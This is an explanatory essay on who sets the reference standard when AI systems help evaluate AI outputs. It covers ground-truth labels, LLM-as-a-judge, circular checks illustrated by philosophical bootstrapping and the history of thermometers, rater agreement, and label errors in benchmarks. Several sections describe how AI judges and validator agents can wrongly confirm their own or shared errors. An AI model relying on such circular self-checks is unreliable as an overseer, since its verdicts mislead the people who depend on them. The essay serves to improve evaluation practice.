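# Who sets the standard of truth when AI systems help to judge their own outputs

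## What it means to judge an AI system's output as correct

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does its task. The usual method is to give the system a set of items, such as questions, images or statements, and compare its outputs with answers that someone has settled beforehand. A fixed set of items with a scoring method is called a benchmark, and developers, buyers and governments use benchmark scores to choose between systems. Most of the systems in question today are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request.

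The reference standard is whatever an evaluator compares an output with to decide whether it is correct, such as an answer key, a set of labels, a written rule or a panel's verdict. The same term is used in medicine. Studies of diagnostic tests, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes them, compare a test's results with a reference standard and report figures such as sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). Under a reporting checklist for these studies, researchers should state which reference standard they used and how they applied it.

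Machine learning has no such settled habit, according to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which examines the field's use of the term "ground truth" for reference labels it treats as correct. Researchers in remote sensing have used the term since the 1960s for measurements taken by people on the ground, as opposed to readings of images from far above. In machine learning, the "ground" is often another person's opinion, and researchers call the labels ground truth whether or not they are right.

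### Truth, standard and authority

The phrase "standard of truth" conflates three things: whether a claim is true, the reference standard that people use to decide whether it is true, and the authority to choose that standard. A case that Högberg and her co-authors discuss shows how these differ. A widely used dataset describes the physical features of mushrooms and labels each one edible or poisonous. The labels come from a field guide, which also included mushrooms of unknown edibility. The dataset labels these as poisonous, and no record survives of which ones they were.

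Whether a mushroom poisons people depends on its chemistry and their bodies, but the reference standard is the word "poisonous" in the table. The decision to count "unknown" mushrooms as "poisonous" was an exercise of authority. It is sensible for people who mean to eat the mushrooms, but less so for testing what a program has learned about toxicity, because a program that labels a harmless mushroom "edible" is marked wrong if the guide listed its edibility as unknown.

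Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. That is convincing as a claim about labels, but not about the things being labelled, since a poisonous mushroom stays poisonous under any labelling scheme. Their example from Mars shows how much the construction can matter. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They then relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types, trained a new model and got 92%. Which figure matters depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need all 14 distinctions, and that is for them to decide, not the model. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of the annotation work behind AI, asks who gets to decide what ground truth AI systems learn.

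### An ordinary evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know how well its model labels claims as true or false. It plans to test the model on 1,000 claims.

Somebody has to choose the claims, and that choice affects the score. If 800 of 1,000 claims are false, a program that always prints "false" scores 80%. NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' AI bodies, therefore asks outside evaluators in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), to write down what they want to measure before they pick the test.

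People called raters then label the claims. The company might write a page of instructions, have three raters label each claim, and keep only the majority's answer. A claim on which the raters split two to one then looks the same as one on which all three agreed. The stored labels are meant to stand in for the raters from then on. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer and writer Huyen gives the example of fraud analysts who label a batch of transactions once so that they don't have to review every prediction.

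Next, the company sends the model each claim with the same request and records the settings. If staff want to try different wordings of the request, they should test them on claims other than the ones they will report. NAAIMES counts failure to keep these two sets of claims separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

Comparing the answers is simple arithmetic:

accuracy = (claims on which the model's answer matches the label) ÷ (all claims)

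If 900 of the 1,000 answers match the labels, the company publishes a score of 90%, perhaps with a margin of about two percentage points either way. That margin allows for the fact that another 1,000 claims of the same sort would have given a slightly different figure, but it does not cover mistakes in the labels. If the raters got 50 labels wrong, the published score is still 90%, but the model's real accuracy depends on which labels were wrong. If the model disagreed with the raters on all 50 of those claims, it was right about them, and its real accuracy is 95%. If it agreed with the raters on all 50, it made the same mistakes they did, and its real accuracy is 85%.

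Finally, the score affects later development. The company keeps the version that scored higher, and rivals try to beat it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks also influence which lines of research get attention and money. As a result, a choice made for convenience can last a long time. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were weak. Researchers have since trained thousands of programs that can only read digits at that size.

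### Where AI systems enter

When a model gives true-or-false answers, a line of code can compare them with the answer key. If the model instead has to write a paragraph on what is wrong with each false claim, no answer key can list every acceptable paragraph. A person or a program has to read the paragraph and decide whether it makes the same point as the reference answer, and the best automatic tools for that are themselves language models. An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels outputs, often those of other models. The literature calls the practice LLM-as-a-judge.

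An AI judge takes in the criteria, the item and the kind of verdict wanted, such as a score for one answer or a choice between two. It returns the verdict, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. In the scheme that Chehbouni and colleagues set out, a reference answer is optional. If the judge has one, it applies a standard from outside the model; otherwise it applies whatever standard it acquired in training. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested a similar contrast on exam questions. With a rubric, a written scheme of what earns how many points, small cheap models gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without it, the paper reports, scores inflated and the judges agreed less with each other. Most of the rubric's value came from the official answer.

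Judging is only one of the places where an AI system can take part. In the test of 1,000 claims there are seven:

1. It can choose the items, by searching for claims or writing new ones.
2. It can draft the criteria, such as the raters' instructions on what counts as "false".
3. It can do the labelling in place of some or all of the raters.
4. It can advise the raters, who see its suggested label or summary before they give their own.
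5. It can judge the model's answers.
6. It can supply the evidence, by finding or summarising the sources that raters and judges consult.
7. Its verdicts can train the next model, which then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

People hand over these jobs because human review is expensive, because there is far more output than they can read, and because few of them can check some of the tasks. Huyen observes that most adults can spot an error in a first-grader's sums, but hardly any can spot one in doctoral mathematics. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) used a language model to mark whole student-style projects because there were too many to mark by hand. Before relying on the model, the researchers compared its marks with human marks on part of the collection.

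Some projects use AI at one or two of these points and have a person do the final review. For *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of medical answers about pancreatic cancer, two doctors in specialist training independently wrote grading criteria for each group of questions. A language model polished the criteria and merged the two versions, and a third doctor reviewed the result. To check whether the polished criteria made sense, the team compared the scores those criteria produced for larger and smaller models of the same family. The team was therefore using the behaviour of AI models as evidence about the standard for judging AI models. This seems fairly harmless here, because doctors wrote the original criteria and reviewed the merged version.

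AI systems have a larger role in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers that no program can verify. According to its statement on the use of language models, one model generated both the conversations for a test set and the reference labels, and a second round of annotation then covered 50 items. *Autorubric* also reports that language models acted as judges and that one supplied the reward signal in training.

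The fullest case is BenchHarness, a system for producing benchmarks on request, which Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*. A user describes in a sentence what to test, and AI agents look for suitable existing datasets, design the items, search the web for supporting evidence, write the questions and reference answers, and review their own drafts. The team used the language model GPT-6.1-Sol to construct 16 benchmarks of 200 items each this way. The same model was then one of two AI judges of the benchmarks' quality. Human reviewers, also using GPT-6.1-Sol for help, checked every reference answer and found between 96% and 100% of the items correct, depending on the benchmark.

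None of this proves that the benchmarks are bad. The raw material came from datasets that already had annotations, the other AI judge was a different developer's model, and two people independently reviewed 50 items per benchmark for evidence and fit to the task. Still, the arithmetic above is relevant to how BenchHarness refines a benchmark after a model has taken it. An agent checks the reference answers only for the items the model got wrong, so this step would miss any mistake that the model and the reference answer share.

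### Three kinds of question

How much harm an AI system can do by helping to judge its own outputs depends on what question the evaluator is asking. For example, a post might read, "Officials counted 41,212 votes in a county with 40,900 registered voters. Draw your own conclusions."

Whether officials counted 41,212 votes is a question with an outside answer. There is a tally, and people can recount the ballots. Mathematical proofs belong here, and so does much computer code. If a program should find the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20, one can run it and see whether it returns 5, whatever any judge thinks of its style. AI can still corrupt such a check by writing a wrong answer key or a poor set of tests. But the error stays discoverable, since anybody with the time and skill can go back to the ballots or the proof. (Definitions do creep in even here. Högberg and colleagues mention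 a catalogue of "fresh" craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact, so some that really were fresh probably got the wrong label.)

Whether the post is misleading is a question of interpretation. Perhaps the county lets people register on election day and the figure for registered voters is a week old. One reader sees an insinuation of fraud, another sees a clumsy request for an explanation, and neither is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. It distinguishes between making raters pick a single option and letting them mark every option they find reasonable. Under the single-choice rule, a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible has to pick one, and the stored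 label doesn't record the doubt. In the paper's test of five commercial language models rating online comments for toxicity, the model that the usual single-label methods picked as the best judge did 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

When an AI system interprets a post, the standard for judging its answer is how people read the post, since there is no separate record to consult. The check therefore depends on people reading the post for themselves. If they have all seen the system's summary first, their agreement with the system partly reflects the summary's influence. An evaluator who suspects this has to find people who have not seen the summary.

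Whether the post breaks a platform's policy on election claims is a question of rule, which someone has the authority to settle. Guerdan and colleagues describe a filter that may suppress a comment when the chance that a rater calls it toxic reaches some cut-off, and they call that cut-off a policy decision. The makers of the comment dataset in their experiment set it at 0.5. A comment that 40% of raters call toxic stays up under that rule but comes down under a cut-off of 0.3, and no further fact about the comment would show which cut-off is right. The danger of circularity here is that an AI system may apply the rule and also help to redraft it whenever its verdicts differ from the raters'. The two can then end in perfect agreement because the rule has changed. To notice this, somebody needs the old text of the rule and a person who answers for the change.

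A true-or-false label doesn't show which of these questions the raters were answering. If 700 of the company's 1,000 claims can be checked against an outside answer and the other 300 depend on interpretation, a score of 90% could combine 100% on the factual claims with only 67% on the interpretive ones.

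## When a circular check proves nothing

Suppose the company with 1,000 labelled claims begins to doubt its labels. It needs a method for finding the wrong ones, and it wants evidence that the method works before relying on it. The obvious test is whether the method gives the right answer on claims whose truth the company already knows, but the company wanted a method because it didn't know which labels were right.

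Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who wrote around 200 AD, used it against the Stoics, who thought that people could recognise certain impressions as true by their clarity. Sextus pointed out that people disagree about whether any such criterion of truth exists. They would need a criterion they all accept to settle the disagreement, but they can't have one until it is settled. Sextus was a Pyrrhonist, a member of a school of sceptics who suspended judgement when they reached this kind of stalemate.

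### Start from cases, start from a method, or give up

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), splits the problem into two questions: what we know, and how we decide whether we know it. He borrows Descartes's example of someone who wants to remove the bad apples from a pile before they spoil the rest. This is easy because people know how a bad apple looks and feels. But anyone who proposes a list of marks for recognizing good beliefs has to show that the marks pick out the good ones, and to do that they must already know some good beliefs.

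A sceptic holds that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other, so nobody can answer either. Those Chisholm calls methodists begin with an answer to B, how to decide whether we know something. John Locke decided that a good belief is one that comes from sense experience, and sorted beliefs by that rule. Chisholm objects that the rule is sweeping and arbitrary, since Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He adds that it also rejects good beliefs, since David Hume, who followed the rule further, virtually conceded that nobody could know whether there are trees or houses. Particularists begin with an answer to A, what we know. Chisholm's best example is G. E. Moore, who would hold up a hand, declare that he knew it was a hand, and count any theory that implied otherwise as refuted.

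Chisholm is a particularist. He starts from clear cases of knowledge, generalises from them to rules, and trusts the senses and memory until there is a reason to doubt them on a particular occasion. He doesn't claim to refute the sceptic, and concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". He defends his own way of begging it on the ground that we do know many things.

People who evaluate AI systems face the same choice. They can settle the cases first, by building a gold set (a small collection of items with carefully agreed labels) and judging methods against it, or they can settle the method first, by writing a rubric. Most evaluators probably go back and forth between the two, amending a rubric when a plainly good answer scores badly under it.

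If every standard begs some question in the end, as Chisholm admits, then finding a circle in an AI evaluation is not yet an objection to it. A critic also has to explain what is wrong with that particular circle.

### The fuel gauge

William Alston, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), studied a narrower kind of circle, which appears when people try to show that a source of belief is reliable. If one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and another looks to check, the second person is using eyesight to check eyesight. A camera doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if an investigator found that 97% of a large sample of such beliefs were true, they would have used their senses to count the true ones.

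Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from the simple fallacy of listing the conclusion among the premises. The investigator's list of goldfinches doesn't include "Sense perception is reliable", but nobody can accept the list without trusting perception. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly all basic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such arguments to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

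A fuel gauge is not a basic source, since there are other ways to find out what is in a tank. This makes it a good test case, and in 2000 Jonathan Vogel built a famous example on one, which Michael Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne drives a car whose gauge is in fact reliable, though she has never looked into whether it is. On many different days she reads the gauge and reasons as follows:

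1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the tank.

A woman tests the gauge on a tank each day by comparing its reading with her belief about how full the tank is. After a long run of perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she took every one of those beliefs from the gauge and never checked the tank with a dipstick. If the gauge had been wrong every day, she would have recorded the same perfect run.

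Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this theory, step 1 is justified because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and step 2 is justified because her gauge is reliable. The remaining steps use only ordinary logic and induction. So reliabilism implies that she has a justified belief that her gauge is reliable, which almost everyone finds absurd.

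Stewart Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010) shows that the problem extends beyond reliabilism. Cohen imagines testing his own colour vision by having someone hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his colour vision worked. He knows before the test starts that he will score every card as a success, so the successes can't confirm anything. He argues that any theory has this problem if it lets a source justify beliefs before the believer has reason to think the source reliable.

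### What is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning

Philosophers have not agreed on what is wrong with circular arguments for a source's reliability. Alston thought that such an argument can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. He later conceded that this offers "a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of crystal balls. If gazing into them is reliable, then a gazer can show it from the crystal ball's own record. People who ask about reliability want to tell which sources deserve trust, and this kind of argument can be made equally well for those that do and those that don't.

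Some philosophers say the only fault in Roxanne's argument is that it can't persuade someone who doubts the gauge, since that person will also doubt step 2. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne starts out ignorant about it, and she seems just as ignorant at the end.

Others have tried to ban the step that causes the problem. Vogel proposed that nobody may use a rule to establish its own reliability. Jonathan Weisberg proposed that if premises don't support a conclusion by themselves, adding intermediate conclusions drawn from them can't make them support it. Cohen finds that these bans have odd results. Under Weisberg's, he could know that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its actual colour. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), think a blanket ban goes too far and that modest restrictions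 would block the objection.

A stricter reply is that nobody may rely on a source until they know that it is reliable. This brings back Sextus's problem, because they would have to learn that from another source, whose reliability they would also have to know first, and so on. Crispin Wright tries to stop the regress by saying that people are entitled to trust certain fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. James Van Cleve argues that only theories that lead to scepticism avoid bootstrapping, and he would rather accept bootstrapping.

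People accept circular support for the reliability of their eyesight because they have no independent way to check it. That may be reasonable, but it doesn't excuse much in the evaluation of AI. Evaluators can check a language model against ballots, documents and other people, and skipping those checks is a choice.

Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful here. He thinks Roxanne's procedure is objectionable because it is a "no-lose investigation", which he illustrates with a story. A king has heard an unreliable rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, telling true ones if he is a ladies' man and inventing convincing ones if he isn't. Giacomo spends the evening telling such tales. Even if every word is true, the king has learned nothing about the rumour, because he had arranged to hear tales of conquests either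 way.

Titelbaum defines a no-lose investigation of a claim *p*, running from one time to a set later time, by three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for *p*.
2. She knows at the start that she will have no justification for not-*p* at the end.
3. She knows at the start that if *p* is true, she will have justification for *p* at the end.

He argues that a correct theory of knowledge shouldn't allow such investigations, apart from a few exceptions such as cases of memory loss. The underlying idea is much older than the Roxanne example. Karl Popper held that a theory can be tested only if it is falsifiable, and Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false.

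Vogel had doubted this diagnosis. The process by which a person knows that she is conscious could never lead her to conclude that she isn't, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that she never meets his first condition, because there is no time at which she can investigate whether she is conscious and still lacks justification for believing it. This seems right, and it also shows that timing matters, because a check can prove something only while the question is still open.

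### Thermometers before there was a true one

Some circular checks do produce knowledge, and the best-known example is the thermometer, whose history Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divide the space between them evenly. But liquids expand differently. According to figures from Chang's book in NYU lecture slides, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

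To find out which one was right, scientists would have had to compare each liquid with the true temperature, which they could measure only with thermometers. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists needed a law to infer temperature from a liquid's volume, but they couldn't test that law without already having temperature measurements.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature of anything. He took thermometers of a single type, varied how they were made, and checked whether they still agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when he changed the density of the air inside, so he preferred them.

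Regnault judged types of thermometer by comparability, the requirement that instruments of one type give the same value in the same situation. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. The test was informative because any type of thermometer could fail it, including the one Regnault eventually recommended.

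Still, passing doesn't prove that a thermometer is right. According to the slides from NYU, Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature. His comparisons also stopped at roughly 340°C. If air thermometers all departed from the true temperature in the same way, they would have agreed perfectly. Comparison can't reveal a shared error, which is a mistake that the thing under test and the thing testing it both make.

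Agreement counts for more when instruments work in different ways. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, or measuring the expansion of air. In Chang's judgement, each of these was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. That strength is real, because cooling and expansion are different processes, and it would be quite a coincidence if both methods were off by the same amount.

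Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use what they learn with it to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, and later used thermometers to show that the feeling was sometimes wrong. There was never a final proof, and somebody had to decide when the agreement was good enough to build on. But this kind of circular check can reveal errors in the standard it started from, whereas nothing Roxanne writes down could ever lead her to correct her gauge.

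### Could it have failed?

Before running a check, an evaluator can ask whether the procedure could return a bad verdict if the system were bad. A check with a dipstick could, unlike one with Roxanne's notebook.

Whether a circular check proves anything depends on which fault it is meant to detect. Cohen grants that his card test could give him reason to distrust his eyes if, for example, the colours seemed to flicker. But if red things always looked green to him, he would still pass. Similarly, an evaluator who runs an AI judge twice on each answer can catch one whose verdicts are close to random, but not one that consistently gives long answers higher marks.

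A possible failure is also not enough by itself. A coin toss could fail a bad system, but it would fail a good one just as often, so the verdict has to be likelier when the system is bad. How much likelier depends on shared errors. Suppose the company's model mislabels 100 of the 1,000 claims and an AI judge marks the labels without an answer key. Suppose also that the judge never marks a correct label wrong. Then

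reported error rate = true error rate × share of the errors that the judge does not make itself

If the judge would have made 80 of the 100 mistakes too, it catches the other 20, and the company reports an accuracy of 98% when the true figure is 90%. If the next version of the model makes 200 mistakes and the judge shares the same proportion of them, the company reports 96% when the true figure is 80%. The check detects the decline but shows a drop of two points instead of ten. If the judge shares every error, it reports 100% for both versions, as Roxanne would. The company can't tell which of these situations it is in from the judge's verdicts alone, so it needs labels from another source.

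### Is judging by language model "circular by construction"?

Romanchuk and Bondar make a much stronger claim in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (January 2026). They argue that when one language model judges another, the justification is "circular by construction", and that no improvement in the models can fix this.

The authors study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and calculators. In common designs, the software records whatever a tool returns as an observation. But the tool may itself be a language model. In one of their examples, the agent consults a "risk expert", a second model returns the words "High risk", and the software records this as it would a sensor reading, although nobody has observed anything. The authors use the term "semantic laundering" for this process, in which a poorly supported claim comes to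 count as well supported because it has passed through a trusted interface.

They define the warrant of a claim as a pair ⟨*O*, *I*⟩, where *O* is the set of observations that ground the claim and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from them to it. A reasoning step strengthens the warrant only if it adds new observations or new, externally established rules, such as a mathematical derivation, so a more eloquent argument from the same observations does not strengthen it.

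Their central theorem, "Inevitable Self-Licensing", rests on three assumptions about the software:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever sort of tool produced it.
3. It lets statements generated by a model influence which statements the system will assert.

Suppose an agent generates a statement *p*₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns *p*₂. The system accepts *p*₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of *p*₁. A product of the same process that made *p*₁ has then helped to justify *p*₁. Using a stronger second model would not change this structure.

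This is correct for many real systems. The paper describes an "analyst" agent which states that a task should have priority and a "validator" agent which replies that the analysis is correct, after which the software marks the claim as validated. If the validator had only the analyst's text and its own training to go on, *O* is the same as before. The validator might have objected to a bad analysis, and a stronger model might well object more often, but nobody can tell how often from the word "validated". The company that has its model grade its own labels without an answer key is in the same position.

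The proof is weaker at its last step, which moves from "the same type of statement" to "the same process". Checking one witness's testimony against another's isn't circular just because both are testimony. The value of the check depends on whether the witnesses would make the same mistakes. Regnault, similarly, compared thermometers with other thermometers. Romanchuk and Bondar cite evidence that AI judges are biased, including towards their own outputs, and treat this bias as a symptom of the architecture. Shared errors would explain it equally well, and the extent to which judges share errors can vary.

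The argument also fails when the judge gets evidence from outside. Suppose the claim is that officials counted 41,212 votes, and the judge is given the county's tally sheet. The sheet is a new observation, so by the paper's own definition the warrant can increase. Even a copy of the model that made the claim could now reject it, because the figure is on the sheet. The judge might misread the sheet. Romanchuk and Bondar's principle of warrant erosion covers this: interpretation doesn't automatically preserve a claim's link to what makes it true. That is fair, but people can find out how often the link survives by reading fifty sheets themselves.

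The same reasoning counts against Romanchuk and Bondar's statement that calibrating the judge can't help. If calibration means comparing the judge's verdicts with labels that people made without it, then it adds observations. If Roxanne has checked her gauge with a dipstick for a month, she can reasonably stop using the dipstick, at least until something about the car changes. Statistical methods for correcting an AI judge's scores also depend on a sample of such labels. Romanchuk and Bondar would not count the judge's good record as a validated rule, since its outputs are still what they call stochastic generation. But sensors make errors too, and people trust them because somebody calibrated them.

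The authors limit the theorem to systems that meet their three assumptions, and as a remedy they propose labeling every tool by what it does. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce statements that the system must never record as observations. This labeling seems well worth doing because it would stop the "risk expert" from passing as a sensor, but it would not catch a database whose entries came from a language model. For instance, a tool that looked up *Autorubric*'s model-generated reference labels in a table would count as an observer.

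## How people make reference standards, and how good these are

Few evaluations of language models have a simple, direct way to measure the truth. The nearest thing is usually a set of labels from people who have not seen the model's answers, and how well these labels work depends on how people make them.

### From instructions to labels

Making a reference standard begins with written guidelines for raters. For the company's 1,000 claims, the guidelines must cover whether a statement that was true last year counts as false, how to handle jokes, and whether raters may look things up. A sensible team has several raters try a draft on the same 50 claims, then rewrites the passages that led them to disagree.

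Next the team picks its raters. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments, are cheap and quick. Doctors and lawyers cost more and take longer. To catch people who click at random or misunderstand the rules, the team can mix in items from a gold set and check each rater's answers. Fifty such items give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. A rater who gets 45 right scores 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. If the gold set contains mistakes, raters who answer those items correctly are marked wrong.

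Several people then label each item, because one person's slips are hard to tell from that person's judgement. Suppose each rater is right about 80% of true-or-false claims and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three raters is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%, and the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But if all the raters fall for the same forged quotation, five of them are no better than one.

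A majority vote gives a careful rater no more weight than a careless one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative. They had patient records in mind, and wanted to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing any patient's true answer. Applied to the company's claims, the method goes roughly like this:

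1. Guess the label of every claim by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with those guesses, and estimate how often that rater calls a true claim false or a false claim true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method puts one rater's accuracy at 95% and two others' at 60%. The accurate rater calls a claim false and the other two call it true. If true and false claims are equally common, the odds that the claim is false are

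(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 19 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 8.4

That is a probability of 89%, so the method overrules the majority.

The method estimates each rater's reliability only from how the raters agree with one another, so it is circular in the same way as Regnault's comparison of thermometers. It can identify a careless rater, but it assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. If most of them share a misconception, the method will treat it as true and rate a person who knows better as less reliable.

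In adjudication, a senior person decides the disputed items, which adds a new judgement and perhaps new evidence. But adjudicators often see only the items the raters disagreed on, so they miss mistakes that all the raters made.

### Agreement beyond chance

Teams usually report how well their raters agreed, but the raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because raters agree on some claims by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 claims true or false, each marks 20 false, and they agree on 84. If each had chosen those 20 at random, they would on average both say "false" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims and both say "true" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for 68% agreement by chance.

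Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this. It divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This 0.5 is so much lower than 84% because both raters marked most claims true, so they would often have agreed by chance. They both marked 12 claims false and 72 true, and each marked another 8 false that the other marked true. They therefore agreed on only 12 of the 28 claims that at least one of them marked false, which is a concern for a company that mainly wants to catch false claims.

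Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each rater had marked 50 claims false and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, so two raters who learned the same mistaken rule can reach a kappa of 1.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Most were too big to check by hand, so the researchers had models predict each item's label and flagged items whose labels differed from the predictions, allowing for classes that people often confuse, such as tigers and cheetahs. They then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers and asked whether they saw the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither.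 They counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it, which happened for about half the flagged items.

The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. Datasets that relied more on automated collection generally had more errors, so human raters did not cause all of them. The figures are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged items, and a wrong label was unlikely to be flagged if the model also predicted it.

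"Error" covers several things here. Of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, the workers agreed on the model's suggested label in 1,428. In 597 they saw both labels in the picture, in 293 they saw neither, and in 598 they reached no majority. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 errors. Many of these items probably had more than one defensible label, including the one counted as an error.

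Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image collection. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned the labelling process's systematic mistakes. The models are long out of date, but the finding shows that a model trained on human labels can come to share human errors.

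Later audits have found similar problems. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), experts reviewed 200 labels from each of four datasets used to test whether programs can find objects in pictures. In one dataset, a woman holding an umbrella had been counted twice. In another, made up of street scenes, the label "truck" included buses. The experts didn't always agree. When three reviewers graded 196 items as "no", "maybe" or "clearly", 83% of their individual verdicts matched the reviewers' average, and every mismatch involved a "maybe".

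Difficult benchmarks can have a larger share of wrong labels, because developers may build them by keeping only the items that a strong model gets "wrong". Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, and the model recognises 90% of the objects. It fails on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled images. It is also marked wrong on about 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones, because it gives the true answer. The harder test then has about 140 images, and about a third of them have wrong labels.

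*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks of this kind. One volunteer, working blind, marked the labels of 200 images from each of two sources as correct, wrong or unclear. The researchers also tested the volunteer on images whose true labels they knew, and corrected the results for the volunteer's own errors. The standard arithmetic for such a correction is

true share of wrong labels = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

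where *q* is the share of labels the annotator calls wrong, *t* is the share of wrong labels the annotator catches, and *f* is the share of correct labels the annotator calls wrong by mistake. An annotator who flags 35% of labels, catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones has found a true error rate of 40%. In one part of a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard, an estimate that also used AI judges came to 47%. That figure depends heavily on one person's eye, but even half of it would make a poor answer key.

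### Expert labels at one hospital

Using experts doesn't remove the problem. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 as it considered five AI tools for reading medical images. The managers, mostly practising radiologists, first looked at the tools' published scores, which were mainly AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

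The scores were high, so the managers ran pilots on the hospital's own cases and had to produce their own reference standard for each pilot.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' reference standard | Hospital's reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
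| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results, or a diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

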